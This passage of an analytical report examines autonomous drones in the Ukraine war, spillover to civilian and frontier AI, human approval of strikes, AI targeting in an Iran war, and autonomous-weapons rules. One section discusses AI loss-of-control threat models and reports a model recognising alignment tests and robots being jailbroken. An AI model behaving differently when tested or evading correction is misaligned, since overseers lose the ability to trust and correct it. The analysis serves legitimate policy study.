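A US Marine launched a Neros attack drone near Okinawa in September 2026, so the equipment has already reached the region, but the distances there make it less useful. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and Okinawa is roughly 600 km from Taiwan. An FPV drone with a 20 km range could help defend a beach against landing craft but could not cross the strait. A Hornet could cross the strait but not reach Taiwan from Okinawa.

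The sea also changes which functions are worth automating. Open water has almost no features for visual navigation to match, and ships aren't confined to roads. Suppose a drone flies 200 km at 150 km/h towards a ship moving at 30 km/h. The flight takes 80 minutes, in which the ship can travel 40 km in any direction, so without updates the drone would have to search about 5,000 square kilometres. Terminal guidance would be of little use until the ship was found, so the drone would need either a long-range link or the ability to search and choose by itself. Recognising a ship against water should be easier than recognising a gun under netting.

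Fast adaptation may be harder as well. Ukrainian engineers can drive to the units that use their products, whereas an engineer supporting troops on a Pacific island might have to cross a contested sea. RUSI estimates that a new drone system in Ukraine loses its advantage in six weeks. If the war were as short as the 44-day war in Nagorno-Karabakh, there would be time for only about one such cycle. Both sides would fight mostly with what they had at the start, so realistic testing in peacetime would matter more than fast changes during the war.

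Defence against Shahed-type drones should transfer best, because the target is similar everywhere. Merops was used to shoot down Russian Gerans and has already shot down Iranian Shaheds in the Middle East. China displayed a similar-looking drone, the Feilong-300D, in 2024. The Pentagon has not disclosed how often Merops succeeded against Iranian drones, so outsiders cannot judge how well the technique transferred.

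### Would they hold in a richer army?

A richer army may not need to make everything as cheaply as Ukraine does. Russia launched a record 6,663 drones in April 2026, according to Defense News. Sending one $15,000 Merops interceptor against each would have cost about $100 million, compared with $13 million for Ukrainian interceptors at $2,000 each. That difference is decisive for Ukraine, but an army used to firing Patriots at more than $3 million each would already find a Merops 200 times cheaper. Saving another $13,000 per interceptor may matter less to it than having enough crews.

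Rules differ too, but governments can change them quickly when they want to. Lithuania bought its Merops interceptors without competitive bidding, and the US Army avoided a slow purchase by borrowing. These exceptions got soldiers a drone sooner but didn't allow them to rewrite its software at the front. American testing rules would make that difficult for an autonomous weapon.

Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* describes Ukraine as more willing than its Western backers to rebuild its doctrine, purchasing and supply around autonomous systems. Serhii Kupriienko, the head of Swarmer, told a conference in Prague that other middling militaries could improve as quickly as Ukraine had. However, he sells the kind of software they would need, and Ukraine improved while under invasion. Ukraine's record is good evidence that a country can catch up without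 a large arms budget, but it doesn't show whether an army would accept the same disruption in peacetime.

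## Has battlefield autonomy improved civilian or frontier AI?

Civilian customers have gained much less from the war's drone technology than foreign armies have. Few civilian products have clearly improved because of combat, and there is no documented case of battlefield autonomy improving a frontier model. Technology has mostly moved in the other direction, from phones, hobby drones and open research to the front.

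### What civilians have gained so far

In the table, "sold" means people can buy the product or already use it routinely, "piloted" means an organisation is trying it out, and "promised" means somebody has said it could happen.

| Civilian use | Closest example | Stage | What the war added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying without satellite navigation | Skydio's drones | Sold | Trials against real jamming |
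| Air-raid warnings | Ukraine's ePPO phone app | Sold (free) | The need for it, and the sightings it relies on |
| Mine clearance | Image-analysis software and ground robots in Ukraine | At least piloted | Minefields to work on |
| Guarding airports and power plants | Fibre-optic sensors from a British firm | Piloted at a military site, promised elsewhere | Ukrainian data |
| Inspecting pipelines | Drones from the Russian firm ZALA | Sold | Unclear |
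| Farming | Jobs for former Russian drone operators | Promised | Trained people |

Skydio is the strongest case. According to CSIS, the X10D, which the company developed with lessons from Ukraine, mainly addresses the needs of commercial and public-safety customers. A police drone can lose its satellite signal between tall buildings, so visual navigation is useful even where there is no jamming. The war's contribution to the improvement is hard to measure, though, because Skydio already had object tracking and also drew on its own data. The account also comes from the company itself.

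The ePPO app helps civilians directly, but few people outside a war need it. A user who sees a drone or missile selects its type and presses a button. Software combines the reports to estimate where the object is heading. A deputy defence minister said the data reaches air-defence officers within two to seven seconds. The app also warns users who may be in the object's path. CSIS reports that it had 200,000 active users by early 2025.

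Evidence on mine clearance is thin. Bondar's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* says that AI-powered software and ground robots make the work safer and more efficient, which is plausible because a robot can enter a minefield in place of a person. But software that finds 95 per cent of 200 mines still leaves ten in the ground, where a farmer could step on them, so civilians who use the army's software can't accept the failure rate that the army does.

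The British sensing project grew out of Ukraine's agreement to share combat data. Vibrations slightly change the way a buried fibre-optic cable scatters laser light back to its source. The time the light takes to return shows where the vibration is. Light scattered 10 km away, for example, returns after about a ten-thousandth of a second. Software then has to work out whether the cause was a person, a digger or a passing lorry.

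According to Antoniuk, the companies in the British pilot projects are Sintela, which makes fibre-optic sensors; Mind Foundry, an AI firm; and Skyral, which makes simulation software. The UK government says the sensors will first be used at a defence site and could later protect civilian sites, including prisons and energy plants. Pipeline and railway operators used this kind of sensing before 2022, so the trial would be evidence of a civilian benefit only if it showed that Ukrainian data makes the software better at distinguishing trespassers from animals.

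ZALA's civilian drones use software called IRRA to look for faults at energy sites, and for fires and floods. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) cites an interview in which an operator of ZALA's Lancet attack drone described switching on an AI feature called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar infers that the two products share software and that ZALA reused civilian technology for the war. The similar names support the first inference, but they don't show which version came first. Military use could also improve the civilian product, because ZALA can retrain its models on data from both markets.

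The farming example is only a suggestion. In *Аграрии Крыма пригласили операторов БПЛА на работу после завершения СВО* (2026), a report on a Russian regional news site, the head of a farm-research institute in occupied Crimea says drone operators could monitor and treat crops after the war. The same official warns that weather makes AI hard to use on open fields. Farmers were already buying crop-spraying drones in the 2010s, so the operators would bring skills to an existing industry.

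### Could anything from the front reach a frontier model?

| Channel | Closest instance | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Rapid retraining of small vision models | Developers mostly adapt published techniques |
| Data | OpenAI's agreement with Anduril on drone defence | No published gain in general ability |
| People | Technology executives who started drone firms | They moved towards the war |
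| Money | Pentagon contracts with leading laboratories | Small beside the laboratories' other income |
| Chips | A British-Ukrainian project on low-power chips | Exploratory, and for drones and robots |
| Demand for robustness | Retraining on new decoys and camouflage | Each fix concerns particular objects |

OpenAI's agreement with Anduril is the closest anyone has come to a direct link between battlefield autonomy and frontier AI. In December 2024 the companies announced that they would collaborate on defences against drones, using Anduril's sensor data on drone threats to train models. But a model that gets better at assessing drone threats does not necessarily get better at other tasks, and neither company has published evidence of such broader improvement.

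Combat footage is also a small addition to what laboratories can already use. Ukraine's Avengers collection has 5 million annotated frames, whereas LAION-5B, a public dataset from 2022, lists more than 5 billion images with captions. Enabled Intelligence has 500,000 hours of drone video, but YouTube users upload that much in less than 17 hours, based on the company's figure of more than 500 hours every minute. Few users of a general-purpose model need it for military tasks such as finding a gun under netting.

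By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for prototypes covering both combat and office work. OpenAI's revenue that year was reportedly about $13 billion, so the full $200 million, even if paid within the year, would have equalled only about 1.5 per cent of it. Military contracts of this size don't pay for much of a laboratory's research, though it may value a government customer for other reasons, such as political support.

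The chips in drones have little in common with those that train frontier models. UKTN's *UK and Ukraine sign landmark AI deal to develop new technologies* (2026) describes a plan to explore low-power AI chips for drones, robots and other autonomous systems. Data centres also want chips that use less power, but they need far more memory and fast connections between thousands of processors. Drone makers are too small a market to change the direction of chip design. If they bought a million Nvidia computers at $250 each, they would spend $250 million, about 0.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2025. Many Ukrainian modules use cheaper computers, and CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's whole module, including the camera, at $50 to $100.

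Battlefield deception more closely resembles the problems of frontier AI. A decoy tank is meant to fool a vision model, much as a jailbreak is a message designed to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. In both cases developers collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. But researchers were already doing this with altered images in the 2010s, and pictures of decoy tanks won't help a chatbot recognise a manipulative message. A general way of resisting unfamiliar attacks would help both kinds of model, but nobody has reported finding one at the front.

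### A drone's model beside a frontier model

According to Bondar, the V2U, the Russian drone that appears to choose its own targets, runs YOLOv5, a free object-recognition model that the American company Ultralytics released in 2020. Bondar does not say which of the model's several sizes the V2U uses, so the table compares the commonly used small version with Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2's size is public, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep the sizes of their models secret.

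| | YOLOv5, small version | Kimi K2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) | 7.2 million | About 1 trillion |
| Memory needed to hold them | About 14 megabytes | About 500 gigabytes, even when compressed |
| Calculations to produce a result | About 16 billion per image | About 64 billion per token (a short piece of text) |
| Calculations to train it | About 2 × 10¹⁸ | About 3 × 10²⁴ |

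The training figures are estimates based on each model's size and the amount of training data. Kimi K2 took more than a million times as many calculations to train as the small YOLOv5, and the largest models take even more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 250 million times as many as for the small YOLOv5.

Analysing one image takes about a quarter as much calculation as producing one token, so the drone's computer is more powerful than the difference in parameters suggests. Memory is the bigger obstacle to running a frontier model on a drone. The Jetson Orin NX, one of the Nvidia boards used in small robots, has at most 16 gigabytes, so Kimi K2 would need the memory of more than 30 of them.

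A small firm can afford to retrain a drone's model often. Ten passes through all 5 million Avengers frames would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A single data-centre chip doing 10¹⁴ calculations a second could finish in about seven hours, if it could load the images fast enough. The same chip would need about 950 years to train Kimi K2. Trying many versions and keeping the best is therefore a sensible way to develop a drone's model, but far too expensive for a full frontier training run.

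Battlefield and frontier developers have also learned nearly opposite lessons about model size. According to CSIS, the Avengers team found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than one large model. Frontier laboratories have made most of their progress by training larger models on broader data, so that one model can write code, translate and read a chart. A better way to recognise a lorry in a blurred thermal image barely helps with most of those tasks.

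Some drones don't use object recognition. Bondar reports that the basic guidance on Russia's mass-produced Molniya follows a moving patch that stands out from its background, without identifying the object. This is useful for a drone that initially cost about $300, but developers of language models can learn almost nothing from it.

Compression is the most likely exception. Drone makers and frontier laboratories both want models that need less memory and power, so a better way to compress them could help both. But phone makers have wanted the same thing for years, and they sell more than a billion devices a year, while Ukraine made 4 million drones in 2025. Any compression method developed for the war would compete with methods from a much larger civilian effort.

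### From civilian technology to the front

Bondar found that most of the algorithms in Ukraine's terminal guidance came from free, open-source models, Breaking Defense reports. This let Ukrainian firms skip some of the slowest and most expensive parts of AI development. ZIR System, which makes a targeting module, also uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot that hobbyists helped create. The people building these systems often came from consumer technology. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, had earlier co-founded Petcube, which makes pet cameras.

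In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War cited a CSIS expert, probably Bondar, as saying that this borrowed technology was approaching its "glass ceilings". Ukraine was short of computing power and AI specialists, so it could adapt existing models more easily than invent better ones. If that is right, wartime demand for autonomy exceeded Ukraine's ability to do new research.

KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) gives a more favourable account, describing a shift since 2022 from off-the-shelf parts to Ukraine's own military-grade navigation, communications and autonomy. The institute belongs to a Kyiv university and wants other countries to learn from Ukraine. The two accounts can both be right, because a Ukrainian firm can build a new product around an open-source model that uses a general technique developed elsewhere.

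Russia also depends on foreign suppliers. In a set of 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones, Bondar finds that American companies made 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, while China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the parts. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China provides 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. The two findings may not conflict, because Bondar counts only parts that help a drone sense, store or process data, and sorts them by where the maker has its headquarters. An American chip could therefore count as American even if it reached Russia through a Chinese dealer.

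Russian developers also adapt foreign companies' publicly downloadable language models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, for government and military use. Bondar concludes that Russia is not competing in frontier AI, and the country's computing plans support this. Russia wants to expand its capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ calculations a second) by 2030. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take about 16 years even if the full 1 exaflop were used for nothing else.

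### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States has used a frontier model in war much more directly. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and assign targets. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that the Pentagon's targeting platform included Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) reports that Iran has since accused the United States of using both products in its military operations. Iran is a party to the war, so its accusation adds little to the evidence.

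O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer, since many teams worked at once and could have prepared targets before the war. The total also doesn't show how much Claude contributed, because Maven does many things that don't need a language model.

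On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press reports citing American officials say that US forces were involved and that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

The software's role in the Minab school strike remains disputed. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed. A Ukrainian drone developer says in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault,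 according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (Stan).

If the old record was the cause, a more capable model might have repeated the error just as confidently. It would have helped only if somebody had given it newer information and asked it to look for conflicts. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. Lewis was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results afterwards, because without that "you don't learn from your mistakes".

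This is also why the Iran war is poor evidence that combat improves frontier AI. Military secrecy can keep a developer from getting feedback even when its product is heavily used. To use Minab to improve Claude, Anthropic would need to know what Claude received, what it produced and what people did with the answer. Amodei's statement suggests that the company still did not have that information more than three months later.

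### What future spillover might look like

Robotics has the best prospects of benefiting, because robots and drones both have to act on what their cameras show. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that a shortage of data from the physical world has traditionally been an obstacle, and that models trained in simulation often behave differently in reality. Combat drones could supply real-world data, since they make huge numbers of flights in smoke, snow and bad light. The American company Physical Intelligence trained a well-known robot model in 2024 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, so 500,000 hours of drone video would be about 50 times as much.

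But a robot model usually learns from images paired with the commands that moved the machine, and video alone lacks those commands. Drone flights also contain no examples of tasks such as picking up a cup. Perlo and colleagues note that open datasets are already easing the shortage of robot training data. A convincing test would train two copies of the same robot model, one on combat flights and one on an equal amount of ordinary flight data, and compare them on a civilian task such as searching a collapsed building. If the copy trained on combat flights did clearly better, combat would have contributed something that peacetime flying could not.

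Robustness could matter more as language models are used to control machines. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have used jailbreaks to make robots perform harmful actions. Armies have a strong reason to fund defences against such attacks, because enemies will look for ways to carry them out. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, partly because Amodei considered frontier models too unreliable. A military customer that demanded proof of reliability might pay for research that also made civilian systems safer. Evidence of this benefit would be a defence that still works against new kinds of attack and that a laboratory adopts in its general models.

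Software that lets one person supervise many drones has a clearer civilian market. Delivery companies such as Zipline and Wing already work this way, but their drones can usually stay in contact and avoid danger. Ukrainian firms are trying to coordinate groups of drones even as they lose aircraft and radio links, which could help firefighters after an earthquake destroys the phone network. It would be good evidence of spillover if an emergency service bought such software and could safely supervise more drones with it than with a civilian product.

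Defence funding may take longer than the other channels to have an effect. American research spending in the Second World War was followed by decades of additional patents, so the lack of a breakthrough after less than five years of full-scale war in Ukraine does not rule one out. The lack of a breakthrough is stronger evidence against the quicker channels, because frontier laboratories release new models every few months and would probably have adopted a better training method from the front by now if there were one. Military funding would matter more only if it paid for research that the laboratories would not otherwise do, rather than for larger contracts to install existing chatbots on Pentagon computers, and if the laboratories used the results in their general models.

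## Does faster iteration take decisions away from people?

Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and armies have more drones than pilots. Attacks can come too fast for a person to consider each one, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Many people who worry about the drone war conclude that commanders will eventually stop asking a person to approve each strike, and that short adaptation cycles will make this happen sooner.

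Any one of these four pressures might be enough to take decisions away from people. But it would have to affect the decision to strike as well as the flying, and outweigh commanders' reasons for staying in control.

### Do the pressures reach the decision?

Engineers have used fast iteration to restore human control as well as to remove it. For example, Russian engineers made some Geran drones steerable after launch, and operators may have lost the ability to steer them over Kyiv only in December. When a drone loses the link to its operator, it has to choose the target itself only if nobody has seen the target yet and the army would rather have the drone attack something than turn back or crash.

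A shortage of pilots is mainly a reason to automate the flying. If software flies the 15-minute route to a target 20 km away and a person spends one minute checking the target and approving the attack, that person can handle up to 15 well-spaced drones in the time it used to take to fly one. Removing human approval would save only the last minute. That would matter to an army with more than 15 drones in the air for every pilot, or one whose links to its drones do not work for even a minute.

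Speed matters most in defence. If a ship detects a missile 10 km away flying at 1,000 km/h, it has 36 seconds before the missile arrives. Since about 1980, navies have had guns that can fire at such missiles automatically. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h and detected 50 km from a city leaves six minutes to respond. An attack on a parked lorry seldom depends on saving a few seconds. In Gaza and Iran, commanders relied on software mainly because they wanted more targets than analysts could produce.

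Fear that the enemy will delegate first is harder to test, because it depends on what leaders believe. If Russia lets its drones choose targets in Kyiv, Ukraine needs more interceptors, but that does not make Ukrainian drones better at finding Russian lorries. Ukraine gains from delegating only if its own drones hit more targets that way, which was already true before Russia delegated. Combat between machines is an exception. If Russian drones could dodge faster than a person can react, Ukraine would have to automate the chase, though not necessarily the decision to begin it.

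A rival's example can still make delegation look normal. Kempkey and colleagues list eroding norms as one of five factors that connect smaller wars to several kinds of catastrophe. The order of events so far is weak evidence of imitation, since Ukraine tested target-selecting drones in 2024, before any known Russian use.

### Two warnings about 2027

President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI might begin to make battlefield decisions the following year. According to the French report *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine*, he wanted the war in Ukraine and all other current wars to end before armies let AI make life-and-death decisions. KSL's *Zelenskyy tells UN* reports that he had asked the same assembly a year earlier for global rules on AI in weapons. Zelensky is well informed but not neutral. He wants other governments to press Russia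 to stop, and his forces were already trying out target-selecting drones in Crimea.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, had also predicted that by 2027 "human involvement will be fully or partially removed" from decisions about attacking targets, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*.

"Partially" is so broad that terminal guidance arguably met Zaluzhnyi's description years ago, since the pilot may be unable to call off the attack. According to the investigators, the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had already begun to decide in July 2026. Both warnings could come true in 2027 even if most strikes happen as they do now. A more useful forecast would give a share, for example that no person will choose the specific target in a tenth of Ukraine's drone strikes.

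### What still counts as human control?

| When a person approves | What that person has seen | What can change before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Until the last moment, as with a fibre-optic drone | The target, on live video | Almost nothing |
| Shortly before impact, as with terminal guidance | The particular target | In 22 seconds, someone can walk about 30 metres |
| By choosing not to stop the machine | The machine's choice, if the person looks in time | Depends on how long the person has |
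| Before launch, for a fixed place | Maps and earlier images | In a flight of several hours, people can arrive or leave |
| Before launch, for an area and some kinds of object | No particular target | Which object the drone hits |

People can still control a weapon they can't call off. An artillery officer can't recall a shell, but knows roughly where it will land. A person who approves a strike on a bridge before launch has also made the important decision, because the bridge will still be there when the weapon arrives. A more useful test of control is whether the person approving an attack could predict what the weapon would hit.

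Approval for a whole area can pass that test in one place and fail it in another, even with the same software. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military one. If the drone searches a stretch of front where it sees two civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one such mistake is 2 per cent. If it searches a town and sees 200, the chance is 87 per cent. A commander can approve the first search with a good idea of what the drone will attack, but not the second. Limits on the area, the duration and the kinds of object therefore matter as much as the approval.

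Ukraine's plans for air defence would keep human approval but assign it to very few people. Davyd Aloian, deputy secretary of the country's National Security and Defence Council, described to Defense One a network that links sensors, AI and interceptor drones in many places. He said that "one day" about ten people would approve interceptions, and the interceptor would then go to its target automatically. These people could work from Kyiv, Lviv or cities abroad. Ground stations can communicate by buried cable, which is much harder to jam than a radio link to a drone.

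Ten people approving interceptions might not have long to think about each one. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in one night, or about 80 per approver. If they arrived evenly over four hours, each approver would have three minutes per drone. Russia could bunch its drones on purpose, and if half arrived within 30 minutes, that would fall to 45 seconds. If each drone also needed two interceptors with separate approvals, approvers would have about 22 seconds per decision, close to the 20 seconds that some Israeli officers reported spending on each target that the Lavender system suggested.

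Hurried approval is less worrying here than in an attack on people, because the target is almost always an unmanned aircraft and Ukraine has closed its skies to airliners. The network would need stricter checks once airliners return after the war. In January 2020, human operators in an Iranian air-defence unit mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people on board.

### Why commanders hold on to approval

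Ukrainian officials mostly describe autonomy as a means to an end. Danylo Tsvok, Ukraine's defence AI chief, told AP that "it's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield". In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" said the front had "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and terminal guidance, but not independent killer robots. A colleague said both sides could already build weapons with more autonomy but did not use them widely. CSIS found that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack.

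Officials who want Western weapons have good reason to say such things, so actions are better evidence. Ukrainian crews slowed their drones to keep their Starshield connections, even though Russia then shot down more of the drones. NORDA Dynamics extended its terminal guidance fivefold and left the pilot to choose the target. Both armies bought huge numbers of cabled drones with money they could have spent on software.

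A commander has selfish reasons to want a person in control. A person can save the drone for a better target, time a strike to help the infantry, or notice that another crew has already destroyed a target vehicle. A person can also avoid hitting friendly troops. If one vehicle in ten in the search area is friendly and the software cannot tell the two armies' vehicles apart, one hit in ten will strike a friendly vehicle.

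Human approval does not always prevent such mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew approved the launch. A British inquiry found, among other causes, that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado case shows the risks of delegating decisions to software and of having people approve them without time to think.

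If commanders care most about their own losses, they will probably delegate decisions first where a mistake is least likely to harm their own forces. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. Russia seems to have let drones choose targets in Ukrainian cities, Ukraine has run its trials in occupied Crimea, and Ukrainian units have preferred to use AI targeting well behind the front, away from friendly troops. Russia's V2U is a partial exception, since Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk, close to the fighting. This pattern would protect soldiers much better than civilians, who live mostly behind the front.

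### Could war hasten a loss of control over advanced AI?

Kempkey and colleagues make a more speculative argument about far more capable systems. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. They describe three ways in which smaller wars might make loss of control more likely.

A government at war may deploy a system before anyone has made it safe, because testing takes time and safeguards may make the system slower or less capable. A state that has lost many of its officials and officers may hand their intelligence or coordination work to AI, which would give the system more information and power if it were misaligned. War may also make trouble harder to notice and stop, because many AI systems and people interact in ways nobody can easily follow, and leaders who expect a decisive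 advantage may commit themselves early.

All of this depends on smaller powers or armed groups getting AI capable enough to be dangerous, and the paper does not forecast when that might happen. Hurried deployment also requires that safety measures greatly reduce speed or capability, and that armies care more about those than about reliable weapons. Giving AI more power might be harmless, or even improve matters, if it helps officials rather than replacing them and people can still intervene. Better monitoring could make problems easier to spot. The paper treats the mechanisms as too speculative to estimate even roughly, and the question as a priority for further research.

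Ukraine offers some evidence against the claim about hurried deployment. Soldiers there abandoned badly supported guidance kits within months because the kits did not work, so wartime customers do reject unreliable products. But they can only respond to faults they can see. A misaligned system might do its assigned job very well, and receive only favourable combat reports, until it had the chance to do something else. Many strikes on the wrong target, which are much simpler failures, already do not show up in combat records. Fast feedback could therefore make people trust a system more without making it safer.

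Most findings about drones don't apply well to general-purpose systems. The software on a V2U classifies objects in images, but it cannot recognise that it is being tested or plan to avoid correction. A general-purpose model can write code, use other software and follow a plan over many steps. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British safety organisation, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when its alignment was being tested. Good results in a thousand trials are weaker evidence if the system may behave differently outside them.

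The pressures differ too, because jamming affects a small aircraft far from its pilot, while a language model at headquarters is close to its users. They are more likely to give up decisions by approving too many of its suggestions too quickly. Evidence from Lavender and Maven is therefore more relevant to general-purpose AI than evidence from drones that fly without a radio link.

### The rules in December 2026

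No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. The 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

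Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that kill without a person giving the final order, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc reports that, according to EU diplomats, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), CNA attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

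Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, though Switzerland chaired the talks and had a reason to praise them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate the lowest common denominator. The countries agreed for the first time to start drafting, but those with the most advanced drones have promised nothing about what the draft will contain.

The United States and China reached a looser understanding the same week. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Bessent called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", and said it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account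 said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

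Bessent's wording would permit almost everything that drones have done in Ukraine. A single drone strike is hardly a major military action, and a person was "involved" at Zaporizhzhia too, because somebody launched the drones. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower but clearer agreement that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Meanwhile, the US military is preparing to use more autonomy. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the talks in Geneva.

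### Can rules keep up with monthly updates?

Between the Geneva decision and the experts' report in 2028, a drone that needs new software every six weeks will go through about 17 versions. A treaty could then take years more. For example, countries adopted the convention's ban on blinding lasers in October 1995, but it did not come into force until July 1998.

That ban covers every laser weapon specifically designed to blind people permanently, however the laser works, so it has not needed an update for each new laser. A rule on drones could work the same way. If it required a person to choose each particular target, it would still apply as the software changed, whereas a rule that listed chips or algorithms would soon be out of date.

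The wording would also determine how much an army gives up. A rule requiring that the pilot be able to call off the drone until impact would prohibit terminal guidance under heavy jamming. An army at war is much more likely to accept a rule requiring only that a human choose the target, which would allow such guidance.

Frequent updates can still be tested. Running a small recognition model on 100,000 test images takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ calculations, which a data-centre chip could do in 16 seconds if it could load the images fast enough. A government could therefore require a standard test of every update that changes how a drone recognises or selects targets. The slow part would be collecting new test images as camouflage and surroundings change.

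Checking whether another country obeys is much harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone's parts may not show whether a person has to approve its attacks. A treaty could require every attack drone to carry a radio receiver or a cable, which investigators could look for in wreckage. The drones found at Zaporizhzhia would have broken that rule. But a manufacturer could fit a cheap receiver and write software that ignores it. Records of approvals from the operators' computers would be better evidence, but an army at war might refuse to share them.
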